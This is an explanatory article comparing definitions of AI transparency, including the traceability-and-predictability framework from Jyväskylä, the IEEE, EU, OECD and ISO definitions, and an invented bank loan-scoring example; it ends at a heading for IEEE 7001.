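# Defining AI transparency by traceability and predictability

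## What transparency means and why its definition matters

In the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the principle that people should be able to find out how an AI system works, how its makers built it and why it behaves as it does. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have all adopted the principle, but they do not share a definition. Under one definition from AI ethics, a system is transparent when people can trace its features to their origins and predict its behaviour, and when its development was open enough to show who decided what, and why. Other definitions focus on what the makers tell people, or on whether people can understand how the system works internally.

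"Transparency" is a fairly recent term in public life. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, searched for the word in Web of Science, a large index of scientific articles. They found almost no publications using it before 1970 and a steep rise from 1990, reaching almost 7,000 publications in 2018. Physics uses the word more than any other field, so many of these publications are about light passing through materials. The political sense spread in the 1990s with campaigns against corruption, and again after a series of financial crises and corporate scandals. Larsson and Heintz connect the word's appeal to an old metaphor of knowing as seeing, which associates light and clarity with knowledge and a "black box" with ignorance. This metaphor makes transparency sound good before anyone has specified what should become visible, or to whom.

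### Why a model can be opaque to its makers

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If a bank's older program refuses loans to anyone whose debts exceed half their income, an engineer can find the line of code containing that rule. To build a machine-learning model, developers instead choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights whenever the model's output on an example is wrong. After enough rounds the outputs are mostly right, but the rule that produces them is spread across the weights, and nobody has written it down.

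In deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, the weights connect many layers of simple processing units, and each layer transforms the output of the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Developers don't specify these intermediate patterns. They can print out every weight, but they mostly can't work out what a given group of weights contributes to a given output. According to the report, the inner workings of these models "remain poorly understood".

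In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI developer Anthropic, admits that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from a colleague. Developers set the conditions for growth, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. Opaque models are therefore legally excluded from some uses, and Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

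A model that learns from data can become opaque because of the number of its weights and the ways they interact. Learning from data is not enough to make it opaque. A credit-scoring model with eight inputs and one weight for each also learns from data, but anyone can read how many points it adds for income and how many it subtracts for a missed payment.

The weights are also only one product of a longer process, the system's lifecycle. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six stages:

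- collecting and curating data
- pre-training, the long first round of training on broad data
- post-training, which refines the model for particular uses
- integrating the model into a working product
- deployment and release
- monitoring and updating after deployment

The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out. The list also leaves out some important decisions. Before anyone collects data, someone has to set the system's purpose and make a technology choice, which means deciding what kind of model, component or supplier to use, or whether to use AI at all. Evaluation, the testing of what a system does and where it fails, happens repeatedly throughout the process. Eventually, someone decides to retire the system.

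### A bank that screens loan applications

An invented case makes the disagreements easier to see. A bank uses a model to score loan applicants and refuses anyone below a cut-off. The bank considered two models: a scorecard that adds and subtracts points for a handful of facts, and a neural network with many thousands of weights. Staff tested both on last year's applicants. The network was slightly more accurate, and the managers chose it.

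Three people ask the bank for transparency. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank refused and what would have to change for it to approve the application. A regulator wants to know whether the bank treats similar applicants alike, who chose the network over the scorecard, whether a small gain in accuracy justified that choice, and whether a test on last year's applicants helps predict how the network will perform on this year's. An engineer at the bank wants to rerun a single decision, see what contributed to the score, and find out how the network will behave when interest rates rise and a different kind of applicant starts to apply.

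A file containing all the model's weights would satisfy the engineer but be useless to the applicant. Inspecting the weights would not answer the regulator's question about the choice of model, but the minutes of a meeting might, because the question is about a decision people made rather than the network's internals.

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. In their account, a rejected candidate asks why, a recruiter asks how the tool produced its scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates are treated equally. They conclude that transparency is a relation between a system and a stakeholder, meaning someone with a reason to need information about the system. They define a system as transparent to a stakeholder to the degree that its structure can provide answers to that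 person's legitimate questions. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) likewise hold that transparency is not the same for everyone, and the draft engineering standard they describe sets separate levels for five groups of stakeholders.

### A property, an act and a state of mind

Part of the confusion is that "transparency" can describe the system, what its makers do, or what goes on in an observer's head.

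*What is transparency?*, a page from an online course on AI ethics, describes transparency as a property of a system, which is roughly how well anyone could understand its inner workings "in theory". The bank's scorecard is very transparent in this sense, while the network is only slightly transparent. The scorecard would be just as transparent if the bank let no one see it.

*Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021) treats disclosure as the extent to which a system's producers give detailed information about it to buyers, users or the public. The bank could disclose its network's code, test results and training data sources without making the network any easier to understand.

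Understanding is a state of an observer. The applicant understands the bank's decision if they can correctly explain why it refused the loan. Disclosure doesn't guarantee understanding. Legislators in some countries have discussed publishing the code behind automated public decisions, but *What is transparency?* points out that most people cannot read code, and that even the exact algorithm reveals little without the data. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* also cites earlier work by Pieters on a confusion effect, in which too much information about a decision system leaves users understanding less.

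*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) borrows a distinction between nominal and effective transparency from Heald's work on public organisations. Transparency is only nominal when recipients cannot understand or use the information they are given. This can happen when an organisation opens its files but nobody outside is equipped to process them, or when it releases so much at once, sometimes on purpose, that nobody finds the item that matters.

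Understanding has to be true as well as clear. Brännström and colleagues warn that some methods for explaining a model after the fact produce explanations that satisfy people without reflecting how the system reached its decision. Suppose the bank's letter attributes the refusal to low income when the network's decision actually depended on the applicant's postcode. The applicant would find the letter clear but come away with a false belief about why they were refused.

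Software designers use "transparent" in another sense, nearly the opposite of the others. They call a tool transparent when people stop noticing it and attend only to the task. Murray-Rust and colleagues call this "seeing through" a system, as opposed to "seeing into" it. A loan app that returns a decision in four seconds is transparent in the designers' sense, even though the applicant learns nothing about the reasons for the decision. Debates about AI ethics almost always concern "seeing into" a system.

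### Traceability and predictability

Traceability comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to do. A requirement might be that the system records a reason for every refusal. Engineers trace it forwards, from the person who asked for it to the design, the code and the test that checks the code, which reveals any requirements that nobody has implemented or tested. They also trace backwards from a piece of code or a failed test to the requirement behind it and the person who wanted it, to find out why an odd feature exists or whether anyone asked for it. Safety standards for aircraft and car software require records of this kind because a manufacturer has to demonstrate that someone verified each critical requirement.

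Tracing an AI system means following records to the data, components, choices and people behind it. An investigator at the bank could trace one refusal back to the version of the network that produced it, the loans in its training data, the report on last year's applicants and the managers who approved the purchase. An engineer who discovers a batch of faulty loan records could trace forward to every version of the network trained on them and every applicant those versions scored.

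Predictability is the degree to which a given observer can correctly anticipate what a system will do in a given situation. People often confuse it with determinism, which means that the same input in the same state always gives the same output. If we write the bank's network as a function *f* that turns an application *x* into a decision *f*(*x*), determinism depends only on *f*, while predictability also depends on the guess *g*(*x*) that an observer makes before seeing the output. One simple measure of predictability is the share of cases in which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

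A deterministic system can still be hard to predict. The bank's network is deterministic, so if it refuses a form once, it will refuse that same form every time. But a loan officer who has worked with it for years may still guess wrong about the next applicant, because no one can work through thousands of interacting weights in their head. Even a deterministic network might turn an approval into a refusal when the applicant's income is slightly higher. Weather models are the classic example. Their equations can be entirely fixed, yet a tiny error in the starting measurements grows until the forecast is useless.

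The overall pattern can also be predictable when individual cases are not. If the bank sent one application in ten to a human reviewer at random, no one could predict which ones it would send, but anyone could predict that it would send about 100 in every 1,000.

Measured predictability also depends on which cases are included. If the bank approves 80% of applicants, an observer who always guesses "approved" is right 80% of the time without understanding how the system decides. On borderline applications, where approvals and refusals are evenly mixed, the same observer is right about half the time. A claim that the system is predictable is therefore incomplete without details of who is predicting and over which cases.

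### One word in 73 guidelines

The best-known evidence of agreement on transparency is a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, from companies, governments, universities and others. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came next with 68, and no principle appeared in all 84.

The figure partly reflects how the researchers sorted the texts. They grouped explainability, interpretability, understandability, communication, disclosure and other terms under "transparency". Jobin and colleagues found significant variation in how the 73 documents interpret transparency, why they value it and where they apply it. Some call for the release of source code, others for information about how an organisation uses data, what a system's limitations are, who is responsible for it, or how much money has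 gone into AI. The recommendations also seem to depend on who issued the document. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

Winfield and colleagues criticise guidelines for each defining transparency vaguely and in their own way. In their examples, the European Commission's expert group combines traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, focuses on understanding and challenging the outcomes of decisions. A set of British principles for robotics requires only that users can easily tell that a robot is a machine. Academic definitions also vary. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists several competing ones, including "reproducibility" (disclosing what others need to reproduce a system's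 performance) and "intelligibility" (disclosing what the system does, and its limits, in a form stakeholders can understand). *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) goes beyond disclosing information and also requires transparent AI to be justifiable, meaning that someone can show that both the design process and the outcome are ethically permissible and fair.

Suppose the bank tells applicants that a machine scored them, publishes the network's code and weights with an anonymised copy of the training and test data, and does nothing else.

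| Definition | Does the bank pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine nature is plain (British robotics principles) | Yes | Applicants know that a machine scored them |
| Reproducibility | Yes | Outsiders can rerun the test and get the same accuracy |
| Intelligibility | No | Applicants cannot make sense of the files |
| Understanding and challenging outcomes (OECD) | No | A refused applicant has no reason to dispute |
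| Justifiability | Not yet | The bank has not shown that its process or its refusals are fair |

If the managers had picked the scorecard instead and kept it secret, the bank's system would have the property of transparency but would fail every test of disclosure.

A single definition of transparency may be too much to ask for. Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, and wrote a workable one for their own standard. Murray-Rust and colleagues treat the word as covering a family of related ideas. Both positions are reasonable, but they only help if whoever uses the word says which meaning they intend. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* notes that European rules demanding "meaningful information" in "comprehensible language" have left legal scholars and AI practitioners to speculate about what would satisfy them. If a regulator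 requires only that the bank's system be "transparent", the bank can choose a definition that it meets by publishing a file of weights, which is much cheaper than replacing the network.

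## Transparency as traceability plus predictability

The definition that ties transparency to traceability and predictability comes from software engineering researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *AI Ethics in Industry*, set it out as part of a framework they had devised in late 2017 for studying how companies handle AI ethics. Most research on the subject dealt in broad principles, which are hard to look for in a real project. The group therefore broke each principle into smaller items that an interviewer could raise with developers. Transparency has four:

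- 1.1: people can trace the system's features
- 1.2: the system behaves predictably
- 1.3: decisions lead back to individual developers
- 1.4: the strategies behind decisions are clear

Items 1.1 and 1.2 are conditions for a transparent system, and items 1.3 and 1.4 are conditions for transparent development, described as understanding what decisions people made, who made them and why. A company can have one without the other. It might run a simple, readable model whose developers kept no records, or keep thorough records about a model that nobody understands.

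Vakkuri and colleagues write that the four items "should" hold. This makes each one a requirement, but leaves open whether a system that meets all four is fully transparent.

### The four conditions at the bank

The bank in the earlier example chose a neural network over a points-based scorecard because the network was slightly more accurate. Before an auditor can test the network for feature traceability, someone has to define "feature", because the framework doesn't. The word has two common meanings. In software engineering, it means something the product does, such as a button that sends an application to a human reviewer. In machine learning, it means an input variable, such as the applicant's postcode.

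With good records, an engineer could trace the button to the compliance officer who requested it, and the postcode to the loan records it came from and the person who decided to include it. But the network also learns behaviour that nobody asked for. If it has learned to mark down applicants who changed jobs in the past year, the engineer would find no requirement behind that and could trace it only to the training data and the settings of the training run.

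Traceability in this definition may mean more than record-keeping. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), a study of healthcare projects, uses "feature traceability" for the long-standing goal of understanding a system's inner workings, and suggests that AI developers are losing sight of it. The bank's network fails that standard, because staff could retrieve every training record and still not know what the weights do. The scorecard meets both this standard and the record-keeping one, provided someone wrote down where its points came from.

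The scorecard is also more predictable than the network. Anyone with the table of points can work out its result by hand in advance, but loan officers have no such method for the network. The predictability condition as written doesn't specify who must make the predictions, on which cases, or how accurately. The bank could therefore claim to meet it after testing its most experienced officer on its easiest applications.

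The requirement to trace decisions to individual developers reflects a view that their choices help settle ethical questions. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) argue that company policies can steer the work, but individual developers still make many small decisions. In their interviews, they asked whether functions and decisions could be "led back to the individuals behind them". The bank would struggle to answer that question. Its minutes name the managers who chose the network, but those managers are not developers. Because the bank bought the network, it may be able to trace many smaller choices only as far as the supplier. If an engineer there dropped incomplete loan records before training, the bank may never learn that it happened or who did it.

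Knowing who made a decision is different from knowing the strategy they followed. Suppose the managers had a rule to choose the most accurate model, whatever its form. Minutes that recorded only who voted for the network would not reveal this rule, while a published policy stating it would not show who applied it or who decided that last year's applicants were the right test of accuracy. The regulator who asks whether a small gain in accuracy justified the choice needs both the reasoning and the names.

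The framework places preparing for unexpected events, preparing for misuse and handling errors under accountability, although they are closely related to transparency. If a bank's network surprised its operators, a good emergency plan would count toward accountability, but the surprise would still count against transparency.

### A coffee machine that works 8 times in 10

In the study of autonomous systems, Vakkuri and colleagues describe a predictable system as one that "acts how we think it should do in a given situation". The framework does not explain what predictable behaviour is. Vakkuri and colleagues add that predictability can mean consistency. Their example is an autonomous coffee machine that brews successfully 8 times out of 10, which leaves people wondering what happened the other two times and why.

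This account mixes three ideas. A machine is consistent if it does the same thing whenever the conditions are the same. It is correct if it does what it is for. And it meets expectations if its owner can say beforehand what it will do. These often go together, but a few variations on the machine separate them:

| Coffee machine | Consistent? | Correct? | Can the owner foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
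| Never makes coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fails at random, 2 times in 10 | No | Usually | Only the overall rate |
| Fails whenever the tank is low, and the owner knows this | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Fails whenever the tank is low, and the owner hasn't noticed | Yes | Usually | Only the overall rate |
| Always makes coffee, but the owner misread the label and expects tea | Yes | Yes | No |

The paper's example could be any of the three machines in the middle. If a low tank causes the failures, the owner could use a log of water levels to explain them and predict the next one. If the failures are random, no log will help the owner predict which cup will fail.

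Ten cups are also too few to estimate the machine's reliability precisely. If each cup is an independent trial, eight successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true success rate.

The word "should" is also ambiguous, because it can express a forecast or a standard. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone from one postcode, and the loan officers know it. They can forecast those refusals perfectly, so the network acts as they think it should in the forecasting sense. If they also believe the bank is wrong to refuse people for their postcode, the network acts in a way they think it should not. If "should" expresses a standard, the condition measures whether observers approve of a system rather than what they know about it, and a system could fail on transparency for being unfair. The forecasting sense is more useful, since the framework was meant to set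 conditions that a researcher could look for, and people who know the same facts can disagree about whether they approve.

Vakkuri and colleagues call predictability a separate construct but treat it as a subset of transparency in their analysis, because they say a transparent system makes problems with predictability easier to prevent or address. That may well be true, but it shows only that transparency helps with predictability, not that predictability is part of transparency. *Implementing Ethics in AI*, also by the group, makes the same division between system and development, but it describes the system half as understanding the system's inner workings and leaves predictability out.

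### Dignum's three principles

The framework's overall structure comes from Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Delft University of Technology. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) proposed that AI systems should rest on the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability means people must be able to derive a decision from the algorithms and data the system used. Responsibility is a clear chain linking the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed. Transparency covers the algorithms and data, including "their provenance and their dynamics", and requires designers to let people inspect how the algorithms work.

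Traceability clearly derives from provenance. The Jyväskylä group changed the concept of responsibility more. They thought Dignum's chain of responsibility was too hard to act on and redefined responsibility as an attitude, a felt obligation to act ethically. But their framework keeps part of the chain under transparency, which now requires that decisions can be traced back to individual developers.

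Predictability has no such precedent. The closest term is "dynamics", which might include how a system changes over time. Dignum discusses prediction only to warn, near the end of the paper, that people will not always be able to direct or predict the consequences of what adaptable systems do in changing environments. Dignum treats this as a reason to rethink control and responsibility, and never suggests that such systems are less transparent.

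The two definitions differ on one of the designs Dignum considers, a system that chooses at random when it faces a moral dilemma. Dignum holds that such a system allows neither accountability nor responsibility. It could still be transparent in Dignum's sense, because anyone could inspect the few lines of code that make the choice. But if the choice is truly random, nobody could predict it, so the system would fail the Jyväskylä condition.

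### Turilli and Floridi's enabling condition

The Jyväskylä authors describe transparency as what makes it possible to implement AI ethics at all. They cite *The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009), which argues that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself, meaning that it can enable or impair other principles.

Accountability, safety and informed consent depend on information, so disclosure can enable them. Turilli and Floridi mention Ford's recall of 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001, when people's safety depended on the company telling them about the danger. Privacy and copyright, by contrast, restrict the flow of information, and transparency supports them by telling people what the restrictions are, as a consent form does. But disclosure can do damage when the information is false, partial or excessive. For example,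 the energy company Enron's misleading accounts impaired accountability. Some disclosures, such as a notice that a new email has arrived, have no ethical effect.

The framework's claim is therefore stronger than that of its source. Turilli and Floridi hold that transparency may help, harm or do nothing, depending on what an organisation discloses, and they advise deciding case by case. They also define transparency differently, as a provider's choice about which information to make accessible, while the Jyväskylä conditions concern what a system is like and how people made it.

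Turilli and Floridi offer better support for development transparency. They argue that an organisation should disclose how it produced its information as well as the information itself, because a statistical result means little to someone who doesn't know the method. If the bank announced that its network was more accurate than the scorecard, it would also have to say that staff measured accuracy on last year's applicants.

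### What the IEEE guidelines contain

For each of its four conditions, the framework cites general principles from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers. It cites Principle 5, on transparency, for all four. It also cites Principle 6, on accountability, for predictable behaviour, clear decision-making strategies and the condition about individual developers. For the condition about developers, it adds Principle 1, on human rights. The numbering follows the first edition, from 2019, so the authors must have added or updated these references after designing the framework in 2017.

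Principle 5 offers good support for including traceability in the definition of transparency. It defines a transparent system as one in which people can discover how and why the system made a particular decision, and states that transparency also covers traceability, explainability and interpretability. Neither Principle 5 nor Principle 6 mentions predictability.

The mechanisms recommended under Principle 5 mostly explain what a system has already done. A user of a care robot could press a "why-did-you-do-that button" to make it explain its last action. An accident investigator could consult a secure record of the robot's sensors and internal states, like the one kept by an aircraft's flight recorder. Certifiers would receive the algorithms and an account of how they were verified. Only this verification concerns the system's future behavior, and verifying that an algorithm meets its specification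 does not necessarily allow anyone to predict its outputs.

Principle 6 supports tracing decisions to people. It recommends registering a system's intended use, training data, algorithms, optimisation goals and other details, so that it is always possible to find out who is legally responsible. That party may be a company, however, while the Jyväskylä condition requires tracing decisions to an individual developer.

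Vakkuri and colleagues state that the first edition briefly discusses predictability as a subset of transparency. The discussion is not in the two principles that the framework cites for it, so if it exists, it is elsewhere in the nearly 300-page document.

IEEE asks for evidence about behaviour in Principle 4, on effectiveness, but the framework doesn't cite that principle under transparency. IEEE says developers should define measures of how well a system meets its objectives, allow for sampling error, and design systems so that results from many deployments can be combined, as with a fleet of driverless cars.

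An earlier draft comes closer to pairing the two ideas. Its chapter, IEEE's *General Principles*, requires AI systems to be verifiably safe and secure throughout their working lives. The next item requires that people can always discover the root cause of any harm, and calls this traceability. Together, the two items cover future behaviour and the reconstruction of past events, much as the Jyväskylä definition does. But both come under the principle of human benefit, and only the traceability item refers to the separate principle on transparency.

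Traceability and much of development transparency therefore come from the sources, but the Jyväskylä group seems to have added predictability as a condition of transparency.

### The case for requiring both

An auditor can test whether a system meets both conditions of the definition, which is a good reason to adopt it. Vakkuri and colleagues describe transparency as a tangible attribute that people can evaluate, whereas they think trustworthiness depends on how an outsider sees the system. At the bank, the auditor could draw 50 refusals at random and ask staff to recover, for each one, the version of the network, the training data and the name of the person who approved the network's use. If the staff succeeded every time, the auditor could be 95% confident that such records were missing for fewer than about 6% of refusals.

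To test predictability, the auditor could show loan officers 200 past applications and ask them to guess each decision. Suppose they got 170 right, or 85%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. That would be barely distinguishable from the 80% someone would score by always guessing "approved".

Predictability weakens the contrast with trustworthiness because both depend on the observer. But an auditor can count an observer's correct guesses, and it is much harder to count how often people's trust is deserved.

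A second argument is that accountability needs both traceability, which concerns the past, and predictability, which concerns the future. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* distinguishes forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility, which are roughly the duty to make sure that things go well and the duty to answer for it when they don't. It links the first to a system's reliability and the second to its legality.

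Suppose the bank's network begins refusing nearly all self-employed applicants. The records show who approved the network and what test they relied on. The records alone don't show whether next month's self-employed applicants will fare the same, or whether the bank should therefore switch the network off today. A reliable forecast would settle both questions, but it wouldn't identify who should answer for past refusals. The Shorenstein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, says people can stop harms from spreading sooner when it is clear who is responsible for which kinds of system behaviour.

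Fair blame also requires both traceability and predictability, because people are usually held responsible for harm they could have foreseen. If the records trace the harm to a manager, but nobody could have anticipated how the network would treat the self-employed, they identify the manager without establishing fault. The same records are much more damaging to the manager if a simple test would have revealed the pattern before launch.

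These are strong arguments for having both kinds of knowledge, but weaker ones for calling both transparency, since accountability could just as well depend on two separate things. The definition also doesn't specify who gets to see the results. The bank could meet all four conditions while keeping its records and forecasts internal, so the refused applicant would learn nothing from them.

### From four conditions to a deck of cards

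The Jyväskylä group then turned its research into a tool for developers. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020) presents a deck of 21 cards in eight themes, based mainly on the IEEE guidelines and a set of European Union guidelines from 2019. Each card contains an explanation of why a topic matters, questions about it, a practical example and space for notes. A team picks the cards that suit its current round of work and decides its own answers to the questions.

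Six cards deal with transparency: Types of Transparency, Explainability, Communication, Documenting Trade-offs, Traceability and System Reliability. The traceability condition has a card of the same name, and the condition about clear decision-making strategies becomes Documenting Trade-offs. A team at the bank could use the latter card to record why it chose slightly higher accuracy over a model that people can read.

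Predictability has no card of its own. The closest is System Reliability, but reliability ordinarily means that a system keeps working as intended. A coffee machine that fails whenever its tank is low can be predictable, but it is not very reliable. Vakkuri and colleagues also omit predictability when they summarize transparency as understanding how AI systems work and how people developed them.

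The Communication card adds an audience, which the four conditions lacked. Its questions include what the team tells users about the system, whether that is enough for users to understand how it works, and whether they know they are dealing with an AI. A bank that kept all its records in a locked cabinet would have trouble answering these questions satisfactorily.

The deck also makes the definition less testable. In the first version, transparency, accountability and responsibility were each an "alpha", which in the software engineering method Essence means something on which a team measures its progress. The authors tried three early versions on 27 student teams designing ideas for autonomous shipping, and after the first trial they added stages to make progress easier to track. But the students found the method confusing, partly because they also had to learn Essence, so the authors replaced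 the scheme with themes and questions. The change probably made the cards easier to use, but a team can now discuss every transparency question without finding out whether it has met any of the original conditions. The authors acknowledge that there is currently no benchmark for when a system is ethical enough.

Vakkuri and colleagues consider it confirmed that using the cards raises awareness of ethical issues and makes development transparent, because a team's written notes document its ethical decisions. They make no similar claim about the transparency of the resulting systems. Teams may also keep these records only if someone insists on it. Before designing the deck, the group had five student teams use an ethics tool from business. It too made development more transparent, but the students quickly lost their commitment to it once it was no longer compulsory.

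### Inspection and behavioural tests in recent work

More recent work still combines ways of examining a system with tests of its behaviour. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) discusses a later version of Dignum's three principles, in which transparency is the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" the mechanisms by which AI systems make decisions and learn to adapt. Transparency in this version also covers data governance. Reproduction is a tougher test than inspection. An engineer who rebuilt the bank's network from its records and got the same outputs would have good evidence that the records were complete, but a loan officer might still be unable to predict the next decision.

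The same paper reports three prerequisites that the researcher Winikoff proposes for trusting autonomous systems. People need some form of recourse, the system should be able to explain a decision with negative consequences for its user, and someone should verify and validate the system to give assurance that key behavioural properties hold. Explanation covers past decisions and verification covers future ones, so the pairing resembles the Jyväskylä definition, but Winikoff offers it as a basis for trust rather than as a definition of transparency. Winikoff's proposal is also less demanding, because the assurance covers only selected properties. For instance, the bank might verify that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. An applicant could then confidently predict that aspect of the network's behaviour, even if the rest stayed opaque.

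## Transparency as information given to the people concerned

Most official definitions treat an AI system as transparent when the people who need information about it get that information in a form they can use. The Jyväskylä conditions have no such requirement, so a bank could meet them without telling its applicants anything. Under the official definitions, the system's inner workings matter only as one of the things a person might need to know about. The versions written by lawmakers and standards bodies differ on who should receive the information and on whether transparency includes the records needed to trace a decision.

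### The EU's definition, from guidelines to law

The European Commission appointed an independent group of experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. The group received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final version in April 2019. The summary in the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists transparency as one of seven requirements and applies it to the data, the system and the business model.

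The experts divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. For traceability, they asked developers to document the data and processes behind a system's decisions "to the best possible standard", a wording that PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* repeats. The records should show how people gathered and labelled the data, which algorithms they used and what the system decided, so that others can find out why a decision was wrong and prevent further mistakes. This is close to traceability in the Jyväskylä framework, but the experts' version doesn't require decisions to be traceable to individual developers.

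Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as why an organisation deployed the system. The experts wanted explanations to be timely and to suit the recipient's expertise. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and can't do.

The bank could satisfy the traceability element by keeping good records, even if no outsider ever sees them. Explainability requires it to be able to answer an applicant who asks, while communication requires it to inform every applicant, including those who would never think to ask.

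Recital 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act repeats most of the Commission's 2019 summary but leaves out the business model. The recital is part of the preamble and is not binding by itself. It says that transparent systems are developed and used in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". People should also know when they are interacting with AI, and deployers, the organisations that use a system, should know its capabilities and limitations. The recital adds that affected people should know their rights.

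The binding rule, *Article 13* in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, is narrower. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must make the system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" and supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For credit scoring, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

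Because the bank bought its network, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the network gives an applicant 612 points out of 1,000, a loan officer has to know whether that means a 4% or a 14% risk of default. The supplier's instructions must state how accurate the bank can expect the network to be, how the supplier measured that accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. If the supplier knows that a rise in interest rates makes the scores less reliable, it has to tell the bank. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the network performs for particular groups, such as older applicants.

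None of this information has to reach the applicant. *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the information is meant to help deployers understand the system and meet their own legal obligations. A bank that built its own network would be both provider and deployer, so the instructions it wrote under Article 13 would be for its own use.

Other parts of the Act cover information for the public. Article 86 gives many people affected by high-risk decisions a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 50, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to the European Commission, requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. Logging and technical documentation have their own articles. The Act therefore keeps the experts' three elements, but the article with "transparency"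 in its title mainly concerns information that one organisation gives another.

### Traceability under another heading

The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* focuses more on the people a decision affects. Organisations should first disclose that they are using AI, in proportion to the importance of the interaction. They should then describe the system's capabilities and limitations. Where "feasible and useful", they should also explain in plain language which data, factors or logic led to a decision. They should give people harmed by the decision enough information to challenge it.

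The OECD suggests, among other types of explanation, telling people why similar-looking circumstances led to different outcomes. A refused loan applicant whose neighbour got a loan on the same salary would probably find this more useful than a general description of the network. But the bank would have to be careful, because the explanation might reveal the neighbour's debts.

The OECD also says that transparency generally doesn't require disclosing source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. Explanations can also reduce accuracy, privacy or security, and their cost can be disproportionate for small companies.

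This principle does not mention traceability, which the OECD places under accountability. Principle 1.5 asks organisations to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable across a system's lifecycle, so that people can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. The original 2019 version put traceability under robustness, security and safety, and the OECD moved it to accountability in the 2024 revision.

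A bank would keep much the same records under any of these headings, but the heading affects who can expect to see them. If traceability is part of transparency, an applicant might reasonably ask why the bank's records are closed to outsiders, whereas if it is part of accountability, the records may only have to be available when someone with authority investigates. The OECD's arrangement fits an information-based definition better, because keeping a record doesn't inform anyone until someone else can use it.

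### ISO's two definitions and its list of information

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a shared AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which has two entries for transparency and a separate one for predictability. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to relevant stakeholders. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable manner.

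This resembles the Jyväskylä division between transparent systems and transparent development, although ISO's second entry also covers an organisation's other activities. Only that entry requires the information to be understandable. If the bank published test results for the network that only statisticians can read, it could argue that the system was transparent because the information was available. It could not call itself a transparent organisation if it published its reasons for buying the network in a similarly unreadable form.

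Notes to the system entry give examples of appropriate information, including performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. According to the notes, inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. But the definition doesn't specify what is appropriate in a particular case, so the bank could decide for itself to disclose very little. The US standards agency NIST also defines transparency by the information available to people. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues say that standards and regulation still lack a widely accepted definition of transparency, and they consider one crucial for implementing the AI Act.

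A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792, is more specific about the information itself. ISO (2025) published the first edition in November 2025, and it is also a European standard, *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (iTeh, 2025). The standard is a taxonomy of the kinds of information that stakeholders might need, and it explains what each kind means and how it serves their different objectives.

The contents list of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), separates information about the whole system from information about the model inside it. The system-level headings include recommended uses, uses the makers rule out, functional limitations, logging, access to internal elements, and verification and validation. Another heading, "comparison with alternative systems", covers what the regulator in the bank example wants to know.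 To fill it in honestly, a supplier would have to show how its network compares with something like the scorecard.

A shared list makes gaps easier to notice. The bank can go through the headings with its supplier and see, for example, that it has received four pages on accuracy and nothing on limitations. But the bank also needs to know how much information is enough, and the list doesn't specify that. An applicant who wanted to check the bank's disclosures against the full standard would have to buy the standard from ISO for 181 Swiss francs.

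### The definition in IEEE 7001

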